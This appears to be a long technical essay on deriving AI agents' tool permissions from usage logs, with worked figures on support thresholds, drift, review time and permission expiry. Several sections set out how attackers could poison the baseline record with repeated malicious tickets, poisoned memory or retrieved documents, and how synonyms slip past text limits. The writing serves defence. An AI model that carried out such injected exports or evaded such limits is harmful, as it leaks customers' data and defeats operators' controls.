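A log shows only what people tried to do, though they may be entitled to do much more. In *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, Cotrini Jimenez (2019) calls a log sparse if it contains less than 10% of all possible requests, each pairing a user with a permission. All three real logs he studied, one from ETH Zurich and two from Amazon, were sparse. The organisations had approved more than 95% of the requests in them.

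His algorithm, Rhapsody, first published in 2018, has to decide when the approved requests are enough to justify a general rule. Earlier algorithms used a measure called confidence:

confidence = approved requests covered by the rule / all possible requests covered by the rule

This can hide a group for which there is no evidence. In his example, a company has French and American employees in four jobs. The rule "allow all French employees" has a confidence of 75%, and "allow all engineers" has 67%. But the rule with the higher confidence would give access to all French technicians, none of whom has ever had a request approved.

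Rhapsody uses a stricter measure, reliability, which is the lowest confidence among the rule itself and every narrower version of it that still covers some minimum number of possible requests. If the version for French technicians meets that minimum, the rule for all French employees has a reliability of zero.

This gives a test for generalisation in the case of the customer-service agent. Suppose the company has 80 business accounts and 20 private ones, and the agent has issued legitimate refunds to 60 of the business accounts and none of the private ones.

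| Rule | Confidence | Lowest confidence in a group of at least 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Refund any account | 60/100 = 60% | 0%, for private accounts |
| Refund business accounts | 60/80 = 75% | 75%, if no such group of business accounts has a lower share |

A minimum confidence of 50% would accept both rules, while a minimum reliability of 50% would accept only the second. The minimum group size matters because, with a minimum of 30 accounts, there would be too few private accounts to count as a group, and the first rule could pass.

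Rhapsody's reliability measure doesn't account for repetition. Cotrini Jimenez treats a request that occurs 1,000 times the same as one that occurs once, because his data didn't include frequencies, and he leaves their use to future work. Sixty refunds to one account would count as one request. An operator could use the number of sessions in which a behaviour appears to decide whether it belongs in the rules, and reliability to decide how far a rule should generalise.

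Calculating the measure also involves dividing by the number of possible requests, which requires a complete list of them. An operator can supply that list for customer accounts or database tables, but not for web addresses or free text.

Cotrini Jimenez compared Rhapsody with other algorithms on sparse logs. In most cases, Rhapsody's rules approved over 80% of legitimate requests and almost none of the others. Two earlier algorithms, APRIORI-SD and APRIORI-C, approved more than 10% of the requests they should have refused. When they were tuned to approve almost none of those, they approved less than 40% of legitimate requests. A third method, designed for nearly complete records, approved almost no legitimate requests.

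Rhapsody also rejects any rule that covers even one request the organisation has denied, however much support the rule has. This would be risky for an agent if the log included false blocks, because a single refund blocked by mistake could prevent the algorithm from ever proposing the general refund rule.

Rhapsody refuses access when the evidence is missing. Cotrini Jimenez gives two reasons. People complain when they can't do their work, but not when they have access they shouldn't. Requests missing from the log are also rare, so the administrator should get few complaints. The first reason is weaker for an agent, which may tell a customer that something isn't possible instead of complaining. An operator who relies on complaints should at least log the blocked calls.

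### Testing rules on requests that nobody has made

Researchers usually test learned rules on a part of the log that wasn't used for learning. Cotrini Jimenez points out that this favours rules that are too broad. More than 95% of the logged requests were approved, so a rule that allows everything would be right that often. He therefore also tests the rules on requests that don't occur in the log. In 80% of cases, the rules chosen with this test were at least as accurate as those chosen without it. Accuracy was measured by F1, a score that combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of legitimate requests that were approved.

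An operator could test an agent's allowlist in the same way, by generating calls the agent has never made and counting how many the rules would allow. A few invented paths would have exposed the overly broad pattern in AgentGuardian's file-reading rule. Counting false blocks can't reveal this kind of error, because a rule that allows too much doesn't cause them.

Recent work uses language models to write access rules. In *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, More and Sural (2025) gave versions of Gemini and ChatGPT a table of who could access what and asked for a short set of rules that reproduced it. The models did well on small systems, but as the number of users and resources grew, they wrote less accurate rules, and more of them than necessary. More and Sural generated their data at random because few datasets from real organisations are public.

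Their task is also easier than an agent operator's in one respect, because the table shows whether each access is permitted. The correct rules allow exactly the permitted accesses. An agent's log shows only what the agent has already done, so rules that matched it exactly would block every new customer.

### Noise thresholds in process mining

Process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from its records, has had numerical thresholds for rare behaviour for a long time. A well-known method, the Heuristics Miner, scores how strongly one step seems to lead to another:

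score = (times b directly follows a − times a directly follows b) / (the sum of both + 1)

Analysts often set the minimum score at 0.9. A step that always occurs in the same order then needs nine observations, because nine score 9/10, or 0.9, while eight score 8/9, or 0.89. In the 500 sessions, the agent went from a ticket to a summary 496 times, which scores 0.998. It went from a ticket to a refund three times, which scores 0.75, and from a ticket to an export once, which scores 0.5.

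Requiring a score of 0.9 would therefore remove the refunds that Praetor's threshold of three keeps. The method does even worse with steps that can occur in either order. The agent issued a refund directly before the summary three times and directly after it twice, so the score for refund to summary is (3 − 2)/(5 + 1), or 0.17. If the two orders stayed in that proportion, more sessions would only raise the score towards 0.2.

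This is sensible because the method aims to draw a readable map of the usual workflow. A manager who wants to see how tickets move through the company doesn't need the map to show a refund that occurs on 1% of them. But permissions that left out the refund would stop the agent from issuing it to a customer who is waiting for it, so an operator shouldn't reuse a noise threshold from process mining to set permissions.

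### Fixed code and changeable agents

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to work because the code of most programs doesn't change while they run. System calls occur at fixed places in the code, so conditions and loops change the overall trace much more than they change which calls occur close together. The code also limits what the program can do, and an analyst could in principle find even a path that nobody has tried yet by reading the source.

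An agent has no such list, because the model can call any available tool after any other. The order depends on its instructions, the text it has read and the model version. A customer's ticket can also work as an instruction to an agent, whereas sendmail handles it as ordinary data.

Dang supports applying the older methods to agents by citing theoretical work showing that an agent with a limited context is equivalent to a probabilistic automaton. Such a machine has a finite number of states and a probability for each next step, but it can have far too many states to observe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The model may also give every tool some chance of being called next, in which case the equivalence doesn't rule out any sequence of tool calls. A narrow task and a small set of tools make an agent predictable.

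Short sequences can still stop many attacks under those conditions. Dang assembled 1,000 attacks by joining pieces of tool sequences, and only 14 fitted a sequence that Praetor permitted. Praetor's limits on arguments stopped all 14. Forrest and colleagues didn't check arguments, which would leave a serious gap for an agent, because an email to a customer and an email to an attacker can be the same call in the same position. Limits learned from examples don't fully close this gap. When an attacker replaced words with synonyms, 18% of attempts got past Praetor's limits on text, and Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need exact lists of permitted values.

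The original method is also still useful for the tools themselves, since these are ordinary programs. An operator could record the export tool's system calls and detect an attacker who takes over its code. This wouldn't help with the unexplained export, because the tool runs the same code whether or not the customer asked for the data.

Forrest and colleagues built a separate record for each version and configuration of a program. An operator can do something similar by storing the model version, the prompt and the tool descriptions with every session, and counting only sessions where all three match. This does not control for the tickets, which change every day and are written by strangers.

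## Can an attacker get a harmful behaviour learned as normal?

An attacker can get a harmful behaviour learned as normal if the agent reads the attacker's text while the operator is recording. Strangers write the tickets that the customer-service agent reads, so an attacker who finds a ticket that triggers an export can send it again. A support threshold filters out accidents because they seldom repeat, but an attacker can make the agent repeat an action.

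The next table shows the difference for a window of 500 sessions. The last two columns give the number of malicious tickets an attacker would need to send for a 95% chance of reaching the threshold. The 79% column uses the attack success rate from Dang's tests without a firewall, and the 10% column represents an agent that resists most attempts.

| Sessions required | Chance that a mistake made in 0.1% of sessions passes | Tickets needed if 10% work | Tickets needed if 79% work |
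|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 61 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.001% | 103 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from three sessions to six makes the mistake about 1,000 times less likely to become a permission, but the attacker needs fewer than twice as many tickets. Somebody might notice 61 malicious tickets among 500 sessions, but they would be 0.4% of the 14,000 sessions that an agent with 1,000 sessions a day has in two weeks.

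### Five exports from one source or from five

Suppose the record contains five exports instead of one. How much they prove depends on how easily one attacker could have caused them all.

| Where the five exports came from | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|
| One session with repeated calls | One ticket |
| Five sessions with one customer | Five tickets |
| Five sessions with five new accounts | Five sign-ups |
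| Five sessions with five long-standing customers | Control of five accounts, or of something that all five sessions read |

Counting distinct sessions adds little protection on a public support form, where every new ticket starts a session. It helps more with an internal agent that employees must sign in to use, because an attacker would need to get into the system before opening a session.

Seeing a behaviour from several users is stronger evidence than seeing it repeatedly from one, if the users are unrelated. Suppose one in ten customers who trigger an export is an attacker. If all five exports came from one customer, there is a 10% chance that they are all malicious. If they came from five customers who act independently, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But there is still a 41% chance that at least one of the five is an attacker. Five unrelated customers are therefore good evidence that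 honest people need exports, but not that every export was harmless.

Honest customers in separate sessions can be exposed to the same malicious source. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI security agents that look up written advice, notes that one poisoned document can affect every agent that retrieves it, across many users and sessions. Poisoned memory can also carry an attack from one session to another. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents with poisoned memories and found most of the models vulnerable. The planted text stayed in memory after the session ended and influenced how the agents handled later requests that looked harmless.

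An operator can allow for this by counting the fewest outside sources that account for every occurrence. If the agent read the same help article before each of five customers' exports, the count is one. If it had not read the article before one of those exports, the count is two. This requires a log of what the agent read before each call, including anything it retrieved from memory.

The method fails if the agent reads the same article in every session, because every behaviour would then have a count of one. The operator should check that article, restrict who can edit it, and leave it out of the count.

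### What the systems assume about the record

AgentGuardian learns during a staging phase in which users give the agent valid inputs. Abaev and colleagues assume that no misleading activity occurs in this phase. If that assumption is wrong, a single malicious export can become a permitted step unless the operator filters it out.

Praetor requires a record of verified normal operation with no adversarial inputs. Dang states that the system's guarantees do not cover contamination of this record, and warns that a patient attacker could contaminate it to add tool sequences or widen the limits on text. The text limits are especially vulnerable because one unusual string can widen the limit for every later call on the same transition.

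Other detectors rely on the same assumption. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, fits its anomaly detectors only to clean runs. This is reasonable in an experiment, where researchers know which runs contain attacks, but an operator usually doesn't know this.

Neither Dang nor Abaev and colleagues measured what happens when the record is contaminated. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors on unfamiliar tools and on benchmarks they weren't trained on. But its attacker has no access to the detector and doesn't adapt to it, so the tests don't cover an attacker who prepares the record in advance.

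The closest evidence comes from attacks on agents' memories. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes MINJA, in which the attacker can't write to the agent's memory directly and only sends it ordinary queries. The attacker got malicious records stored in 98.2% of attempts, and the whole attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. Another attack, AgentPoison, succeeded from start to finish 62.6% of the time, with fewer than 0.1% of the entries being malicious.

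These results show that outsiders can write to an agent's records through normal use. The success rates don't apply to allowlists, because a memory system retrieves whichever entry best matches the request, however rare that entry is. If an allowlist has a threshold of three sessions in 500, an attacker needs at least 0.6% of the sessions. Systems that accept a single observation lack this protection.

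### What a closed test environment leaves out

Dang's remedy is to record the agent in an isolated environment with synthetic prompts, but this also excludes the unusual requests that real customers make. If the test team doesn't think to include a customer asking for a copy of their data, the record contains no exports, and the finished rules block the first genuine request for one.

Abaev and colleagues produced their legitimate inputs by varying each application's settings within valid ranges. This can cover many topics and email addresses but still miss some workflows, as some of AgentGuardian's false blocks showed. Abaev and colleagues accept that no staging phase can cover every legitimate input.

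In a test environment, the counts also no longer indicate how often customers need an action. Five refunds in 500 synthetic sessions show only that somebody wrote five refund prompts. A threshold of three would reject a task that the team had deliberately included if they wrote only one or two prompts for it. In a fully checked synthetic record, it makes more sense to accept every intended action, whatever its count, and use repetition to find out how much its arguments vary.

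An attacker can also reach a test environment through the content the agent reads there. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers an attacker who controls a web page or tool output that an agent encounters while developers are collecting traces. Those traces can then end up in another model's training data. The attack targets training, but a malicious page could contaminate an allowlist's record in the same way if the test agent browses the live web.

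Removing the contaminated material may not be enough if the agent can change itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), coding agents that rewrite their own code kept the effects of a poisoned benchmark after the benchmark was removed. According to the paper, cleaning such an agent with another benchmark is difficult, though perhaps not impossible. An operator who finds a poisoned test should therefore restore an earlier version of a self-modifying agent before recording its behaviour again.

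### Signed records and long baselines

Sharif's proposed format requires the system that collects events to reject any event with a missing or invalid signature, as well as duplicates and events copied from another environment. An attacker therefore can't insert five invented exports into the log without a valid signing key.

But an attacker who tricks the agent into five real exports doesn't need to forge anything. The software signs each export as usual, because the agent did perform it. The signature is evidence of which system recorded the export, but not of whose idea it was.

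Sharif also addresses attackers who shift an agent's normal behaviour gradually. The draft requires a short-term baseline (24 hours is recommended) and a long-term one (90 days is recommended), and a large difference between them triggers an alert. This would expose a sudden rise in exports, but if the attacker was active from the first day, both baselines would include the attack.

A slow enough increase could also escape notice. Suppose the system raises an alert when a day's exports exceed the 90-day average by more than ten. If exports rise steadily, the average lags about 45 days behind, so the daily number can increase by one every four or five days without an alert. After a year, it would be about 80. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, as would comparing exports with a fixed baseline that a person approved.

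The draft's other safeguard is to compare the agent with similar agents. An attacker could try to distort this comparison by creating many fake agents, so a recognised authority has to sign the list of each group's members. The comparison works best if the agents have different customers and read different documents, because agents that all retrieve the same poisoned article may all change their behaviour in the same way.

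### Review before the rules become wider

AWS recommends updating an agent's baseline continually as its normal behaviour changes. This is useful for performance alerts, where an outdated baseline would produce constant warnings. If permissions were updated the same way, an attacker could get a blocked action accepted as normal by repeating it.

Praetor prevents this by requiring human approval, but approval takes time. In Dang's test of a change to the agent's tools, people approved 350 sequences, which took an estimated 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds each. That may be enough to confirm a familiar refund, but it is little time to trace where an export's address came from.

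An attacker can also overload the reviewers with blocked calls. At 90 seconds each, 1,000 calls would take 25 hours to review, and approval fatigue would probably set in well before the end. Dang suggests having a second language model group the blocked calls into summaries. This would save time, but the summary should state how many separate customers and documents each group involves. Otherwise, 200 requests from one account could look like widespread demand. The second model also needs protection from instructions in the tickets it summarises.

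This review covers only additions to the rules. If the original record contained a malicious export often enough to reach the threshold, Praetor would never block it, and no reviewer would see it. The operator therefore has to review the first set of rules as well. For the customer-service agent, that could mean reading every ticket behind an export or refund and only a sample of the tickets behind ordinary emails.

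### Cleaning the record by a vote

In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues tried to clean contaminated data without asking anyone to label it. They worked with network traffic, where a detector learns what normal packets (small units of data) look like. Their method assumes that any particular attack appears only in a few short periods, so a model trained on a different period should find it abnormal. It has four steps:

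1. Divide 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and train a separate model on each, which gives 100 models.
2. Have every model label each packet in another 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal.
3. Remove a packet if the share of models that label it abnormal is greater than a voting limit, V.
4. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

The vote fails if too many of the models have learned the attack. Let Nₚ be the share of models trained on slices that contain it. Those models accept the attack, so at most 1 − Nₚ of them label it abnormal. To remove it, that share must be greater than V, which gives the condition:

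1 − V > Nₚ

With V = 0.35, the method can remove an attack only if it has contaminated fewer than 65% of the models.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method with two detectors, Anagram and Payl, on traffic from three servers. The real traffic already contained attacks on web forum software.

| Detector and server | Attack packets detected without cleaning | With cleaning | False alarms without cleaning | With cleaning |
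|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without cleaning, Anagram learned the attacks as normal and detected none of them. Cleaning fixed this but usually caused more false alarms. On the www server, a false-alarm rate of 0.34% means about 2,200 false alarms in about 656,000 test packets, 70 of which were attack packets. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending suspicious packets to a slower, heavily monitored copy of the server to check whether they were really attacks.

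The results may be somewhat optimistic because Cretu and colleagues chose the values of V that gave the best detection. An operator who doesn't know which attacks are in the data can't choose V that way. But they found that similar settings worked well on all three servers.

They then put the same attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used to train the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. The false-alarm rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so an operator who watched only for false alarms would have seen no sign of a problem.

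Cretu and colleagues dealt with attacks this persistent by having the servers share models of the traffic they had rejected. Each server removed packets from its own training data if they matched another server's model of rejected traffic. In tests where one server's data was contaminated and the other two were clean, this raised average detection from about 45–52% to 100%. The more careful version of the method did so without adding false alarms, but took 11 to 33 minutes instead of under half a minute.

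Sharing works only if at least one participant has rejected the attack. A dishonest participant could also report legitimate traffic as abnormal and get other participants to remove it. Operators of customer-service agents would have a further problem, because an export that is wrong for one company may be a normal service at another.

### Applying the vote to the agent's sessions

Suppose the operator divides the customer-service agent's 500 sessions into ten slices of 50, and each model is a list of the tools used in its slice. The export appears in one slice, so nine of the ten models label it abnormal. If the five refunds fall in five different slices, half the models label refunds abnormal.

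| Voting limit, V | Refund (50% abnormal) | Export (90% abnormal) | Slices an action needs to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Removed | Removed | 7 |
| 0.7 | Kept | Removed | 3 |

With simple lists like these, the vote is another support threshold, but it counts slices of time instead of sessions. This helps because 20 malicious tickets in one afternoon usually count only once. But an attacker who causes an export in three slices gets past a limit of 0.7. In a 14-day window with ten equal slices, an attacker can reach three adjacent slices in about a day and a half.

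Legitimate actions are also more likely to fall below the minimum. With V = 0.7, an action that occurs in 1% of sessions would miss the three-slice minimum in about 18% of windows, compared with 12% for a threshold of three sessions. Cretu and colleagues wanted to remove infrequent traffic even when it was harmless, because they were trying to model regular traffic. An operator writing permissions should send the removed actions to a reviewer instead of discarding them.

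### Attacks that use only permitted actions

Even a profile learned from a perfectly clean record can't prevent an attack that stays within that profile, such as a fraudulent ticket that leads to a refund. Sharif acknowledges that the proposed monitoring can't detect an agent whose malicious behaviour always stays within its baseline. Similarly, Abaev and colleagues say their templates can't reliably separate ordinary instructions from an attacker's in free text.

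The operator can reduce the damage by limiting the arguments of each call, the sources from which the agent takes them, and how often it may make the call. If the operator decides to allow exports, the limits might look like this:

| Limit on | Example for exports | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Send the file only to the address on the customer's account | Someone who has taken over the account still receives the file |
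| Data sources | Take the customer number from the login, never from the ticket | The agent may export the right customer's record when nobody asked for it |
| Rate | At most one export per customer per week and five a day in total | Up to five records a day can leak until somebody notices |

Limits on arguments work best as exact lists. Dang reports that exact lists for sensitive arguments cut the success rate of synonym attacks on Praetor's text limits from 18% to 0.4%. The 0.4% figure assumes the operator has identified every sensitive argument, and the rate stays at 18% for any they overlook.

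Dang also recommends rate limits against an attacker who has the agent repeat a permitted action many times, such as reading 100 tickets to collect information. But a daily limit can delay legitimate work. If the agent is allowed five exports a day, an attacker who uses all five leaves none for honest customers.

The operator should base these limits on how much harm is tolerable rather than on the highest values in the record. If an attacker caused 40 exports in one day during the observation window, a limit learned from that maximum would allow 40 exports every day.

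## When should a learned rule be changed or withdrawn?

Rules learned from an agent's behaviour become less accurate when the agent changes. Some of that change is legitimate and is called drift. For example, a new model may look up an order before it issues a refund. The operator has to add rules for the new behaviour and withdraw rules that the agent no longer needs.

### Four changes that make old counts unreliable

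Ben Naim names four changes after which an operator should learn the rules again. The table applies them to the customer-service agent.

| Change | Example | Why the old record may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The operator switches to a newer model | It may choose different tools or arguments for the same ticket |
| Prompt template | New instructions tell the agent to offer a refund before a replacement | Refunds become more common and occur at different points in a session |
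| Tool catalogue | The refund tool gains an option to pay into another account | No recorded refund has a value for that option |
| Identity scope | The agent's login gains access to stored card details | The same export call can now disclose more |

He recommends that these changes trigger relearning automatically. The team that runs the agent may not hear about a new prompt if another team keeps the prompts in its own code repository.

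A count depends partly on the version of the agent that produced it. Five refunds in 500 sessions reflect how often customers needed refunds and how the old agent handled their requests. A new model doesn't change the customers, so the operator should still expect refunds. But the new model may issue them at a different point or for larger amounts, so the operator should check the old sequences and argument limits.

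Evidence of harmlessness is harder to apply to a new model. The operator can't use fifty-nine harmless refunds by the old model to estimate an upper limit on the new model's harm rate without reason to think the two behave alike.

A change in identity scope can make an agent's mistakes do more damage even if its behaviour stays the same. With a uniform prior and the earlier cost rule, if the possible loss rises tenfold, the operator needs to observe about ten times as many harmless cases.

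Starting again from zero can be impractical. An agent with ten sessions a day takes 50 days to produce 500 sessions, so if its prompt changes every week, the operator will never finish. A quicker option is to run the 500 old tickets through the new version with simulated tools, then review the sessions where its calls differ. In the meantime, the operator can keep blocking unfamiliar uses of dangerous tools and put the other rules in alert-only mode.

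### Telling drift from an attack

Sometimes an agent's behaviour changes and nobody knows why. Hirschberg suggests checking three things:

- whether the change matches a recorded deployment
- whether the rest of the agent's behaviour has stayed the same
- whether its use of processing power, memory and the network is still within the usual range

He treats a change that passes all three tests as expected and one that fails all three as urgent.

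The deployment also has to explain the change in the agent's behaviour. In one of Hirschberg's scenarios, a data-analysis agent starts using a new access role two hours after its team revised the prompt. He would investigate, because a new prompt doesn't normally require a new role. Timing is especially weak evidence when a team deploys every day, because any change in behaviour will come less than a day after a deployment.

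Suppose the customer-service agent starts exporting records on the day of a model update. The operator can give the new model some old tickets that never led to an export. If it exports records for those too, the update is probably the cause. If it doesn't, the operator should look for the cause in the new tickets.

### What it took to update Praetor's rules

Dang simulated drift by replacing a random 20% of an agent's tools while Praetor kept its old rules. The failure rate on benign tasks rose to 24.0%, compared with 2.0% in the main test. One update with 350 human-approved sequences reduced it to 3.8%.

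The update therefore removed about 90% of the extra failures. Dang doesn't report how many attacks succeeded afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether any of the approvals made the agent less safe.

Dang estimates that this review would take 8.75 hours, so an operator who replaces this many tools every quarter would spend 35 hours a year on it. The paper doesn't describe timing any reviewers or testing how many bad sequences they would catch.

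A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute spends 50 of the 90 seconds available for each sequence reading a 200-word ticket. That leaves 40 seconds to compare a refund with the order, which could be enough if both are on one screen. Checking an export to an unfamiliar address takes much longer if the reviewer has to contact the customer.

The operator can divide the same 8.75 hours unevenly. If 320 of the sequences are routine and the reviewer spends 45 seconds on each, they take four hours. That leaves nine and a half minutes for each of the 30 sequences that could do serious harm. Approval fatigue is a good reason to review those 30 first.

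### How much should one approval count?

When a person approves a blocked call, Praetor queues it until the next scheduled rebuild, which might run overnight. Praetor does its slow analysis, such as calculating limits on text, before a session starts, so it only has to look up the result when the agent makes a call. Scheduling the rebuild keeps this analysis out of running sessions. Each rebuild covers only the parts of the rules that the approved sequences affect.

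Until the rebuild, Praetor blocks the next customer with the same request. Dang's procedure has no step for releasing the call the person approved. An operator could release that call immediately and add the permission later, since allowing one refund is a smaller decision than allowing all similar refunds. Waiting to add the permission also gives a second reviewer time to cancel a mistaken approval.

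One careful approval is better evidence of safety than three occurrences that nobody has checked, so an approved sequence shouldn't also have to reach the support threshold of three. Suppose 1% of blocked calls are malicious, and a reviewer approves every legitimate call and catches 90% of the malicious ones. The chance that an approved call is malicious is then:

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%

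If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of malicious calls, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, the chance that an approved call is malicious is 0.87%. A careless approval therefore adds very little to what the operator already knew.

Even a careful approval covers only one case, so it justifies only a narrow rule. After one approved $40 refund, Praetor's 5% margins would allow refunds from $38 to $42 at that step, and Praetor would accept only text very close in meaning to the approved example. The operator could let one careful approval add a step with these limits, then require more reviewed cases before widening them.

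### Testing a rule change on earlier cases

A new rule can fix one mistake and cause another. Suppose the rules block a customer's legitimate request for their own data, so the operator allows an export whenever someone requests one in a ticket. The customer gets the data, but an attacker can now get someone else's record by filing a ticket, which the old rules would have blocked.

VEPA, the guardrail that Nguyen and colleagues developed, looks for this kind of side effect by replaying earlier cases. A language model turns each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of data and the recipient. Each rule sets conditions on these fields and a decision, for example to refuse to send confidential data outside the organisation. After each batch of feedback on its decisions, VEPA updates the rules as follows:

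1. A language model proposes to add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. A conventional program rejects the proposal if a rule is invalid or if two rules could give opposite decisions on the same action.
3. The program replays the cases that the old rules got wrong and the cases they got right, and scores the proposed rules from 0 to 1 on each group.
4. After up to 30 proposals, the program chooses the version with the highest score on its weaker group.

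The scores below are invented to illustrate the choice.

| Version | Score on earlier mistakes | Score on earlier correct decisions | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old rules | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Allow every export | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Allow exports to the address on the account | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

VEPA would choose the last version, although it gets some previously correct decisions wrong. Replaying cases therefore reduces new mistakes but doesn't rule them out.

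With the default settings, a chosen rule can affect decisions only after 13 labelled cases agree with it and none disagree. One disagreement raises the requirement to about 32 agreeing cases, and two raise it to about 51.

Thirteen cases are still weak evidence. Under VEPA's uniform prior, they give only about a 50% chance that the rule's error rate is below 5%. A 95% chance would take 58 cases. Nguyen and colleagues chose the lower standard so that rules could take effect when feedback is scarce. They also acknowledge that VEPA can use the same cases to write a rule and to support it, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting only cases collected after the rule was written would avoid this, but rules would take effect later.

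Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded cases from three benchmarks and revealed the correct decision for half of them as the test went on. They compared it with LiSA and AGrail, which store safety guidance in ordinary language, and with two older rule-learning methods, RIPPER and Hoeffding trees. The table gives the results for the mixed benchmarks. F1 is averaged over decisions to allow and to refuse.

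| System | Final F1 | Earlier correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

VEPA's 3.8% has no connection with Praetor's failure rate of 3.8%.

The F1 scores include only actions covered by one of VEPA's active rules, so they leave out cases where VEPA had too little evidence. By the end of the separate tests, its active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new actions, depending on the benchmark. VEPA still did best when a language model decided the remaining cases. When Nguyen and colleagues adopted the proposed rules without checking them, F1 fell by 0.13. Removing only the support requirement lowered F1 by 0.03.

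The support requirement also lets VEPA withdraw a rule. A rule with 40 agreeing cases stays active after one disagreement and becomes inactive after a second. But VEPA keeps all its old cases, so a long record can delay its response to drift. A rule with 1,000 agreeing cases could remain active through about 50 disagreements, unless an update deleted it sooner. If a new model made that rule wrong every time and the operator labelled half its decisions, the rule would make about 100 mistakes before becoming inactive. Restarting the count after any of Ben Naim's four changes would prevent this.

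An operator could also replay cases before updating Praetor, but those cases should include attacks. Praetor's updates mainly add permissions, so legitimate sessions that passed before will usually still pass. Replaying old attacks would show whether the new permissions let any of them through.

### How long can a permission go unused?

Withdrawing a permission needs its own threshold, because a permission that hasn't been used recently may still be needed. Cloud providers flag unused permissions in customers' accounts, as AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* and Alibaba Cloud's *Govern permissions with Access Analyzer* describe.

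| Provider | Period without use | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Security Hub | 90 days, which customers can't change | Reports the permission, can suggest a narrower policy, and closes the report if someone uses the permission again |
| Google Cloud | 90 days by default; 30 or 60 is possible for projects | Recommends removing or replacing a role, but leaves the decision to an administrator |
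| Alibaba Cloud | 90 days by default | Recommends a change for an administrator to review |

A 90-day limit is slightly shorter than most quarters, so it could flag a permission just before the agent needs it again. For example, an agent that settles accounts on 30 June and 30 September goes 92 days between uses. For this reason, Alibaba Cloud warns administrators about quarterly settlements and disaster-recovery drills. A permission used once a year would be past the limit for about nine months of every year.

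Google Cloud tries to predict which unused permissions a person will need. If people who use permissions A and B usually also use C, its model may keep C for a person who has used only A and B. This could preserve access needed for a rare task, but also access the person will never need. Google Cloud's *recommender best practices* warns that a recommendation may still remove necessary access.

For an agent, the number of sessions matters as well as the number of days. Suppose customers need an export in 0.2% of sessions. An agent with ten sessions a day has a 16% chance of running for 90 days without one. With 1,000 sessions a day, the chance is practically zero. To be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 0.2%, the operator needs 1,497 sessions without an export, which takes about 150 days at ten sessions a day. For tasks tied to the calendar, the operator also needs to observe at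 least one full cycle, however many sessions the agent runs.

A recorded use may not mean that anyone needed the permission. Google Cloud counts a permission as used even if somebody only tests whether an account has it. An automatic check that calls each of an agent's tools once a day would stop every permission from expiring. An attacker could keep the export permission active by getting one malicious ticket through every 90 days. The operator should therefore renew a dangerous permission only after somebody confirms that a recent use was legitimate.

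### Removing a permission or asking again

Alibaba Cloud recommends disabling an inactive account and waiting before deleting it. It also advises administrators to record the old permissions so they can restore them. An agent's operator can instead keep the behaviour available but require a person's approval each time.

Rarely used permissions produce few questions, so asking about them would not overwhelm reviewers the way asking about everything would. If 40 old permissions are each needed once a year, they produce 40 questions a year.

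Suppose the agent needs one of these permissions for a task once a year, and blocking the task would cost $500. Asking a question costs $1. Each year there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that an attacker would use the permission to cause $50,000 of damage.

| Decision | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| Keep the permission | $50 |
| Remove it | $500 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 90% of attacks | $6 |
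| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% of attacks | $44 |

Asking costs least here, even with the weaker reviewer, though it saves only $6 compared with keeping the permission. If the operator knows that the task has ended, removing the permission costs nothing and prevents the attack completely.

### Why permissions accumulate

Praetor's updates add approved behaviour and keep the other rules, and Dang describes no step for removing permissions that are no longer needed. Suppose an agent needs 100 permissions at any time. Each quarter, 20 of them become obsolete and the operator approves 20 replacements. After two years the list contains 260 permissions, 160 of them obsolete. If obsolete permissions expired after one quarter, the list would stay at about 120.

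The operator should delete a tool's rules on the day the tool is removed, without waiting for them to expire. Praetor identifies tools by name, so if someone later gives a new tool the same name, the old rules could allow the agent to use it without a new review.

Mistaken approvals accumulate as well. If 1% of the 350 sequences in each update are malicious and reviewers catch 90% of those, each update adds an average of 0.35 malicious sequences to the rules. After 12 updates, the rules would contain an average of 4.2 malicious sequences, with a 98.5% chance of at least one. Expiry would remove the sequences that attackers had stopped using, but somebody would have to review the permissions still in use to find the others.
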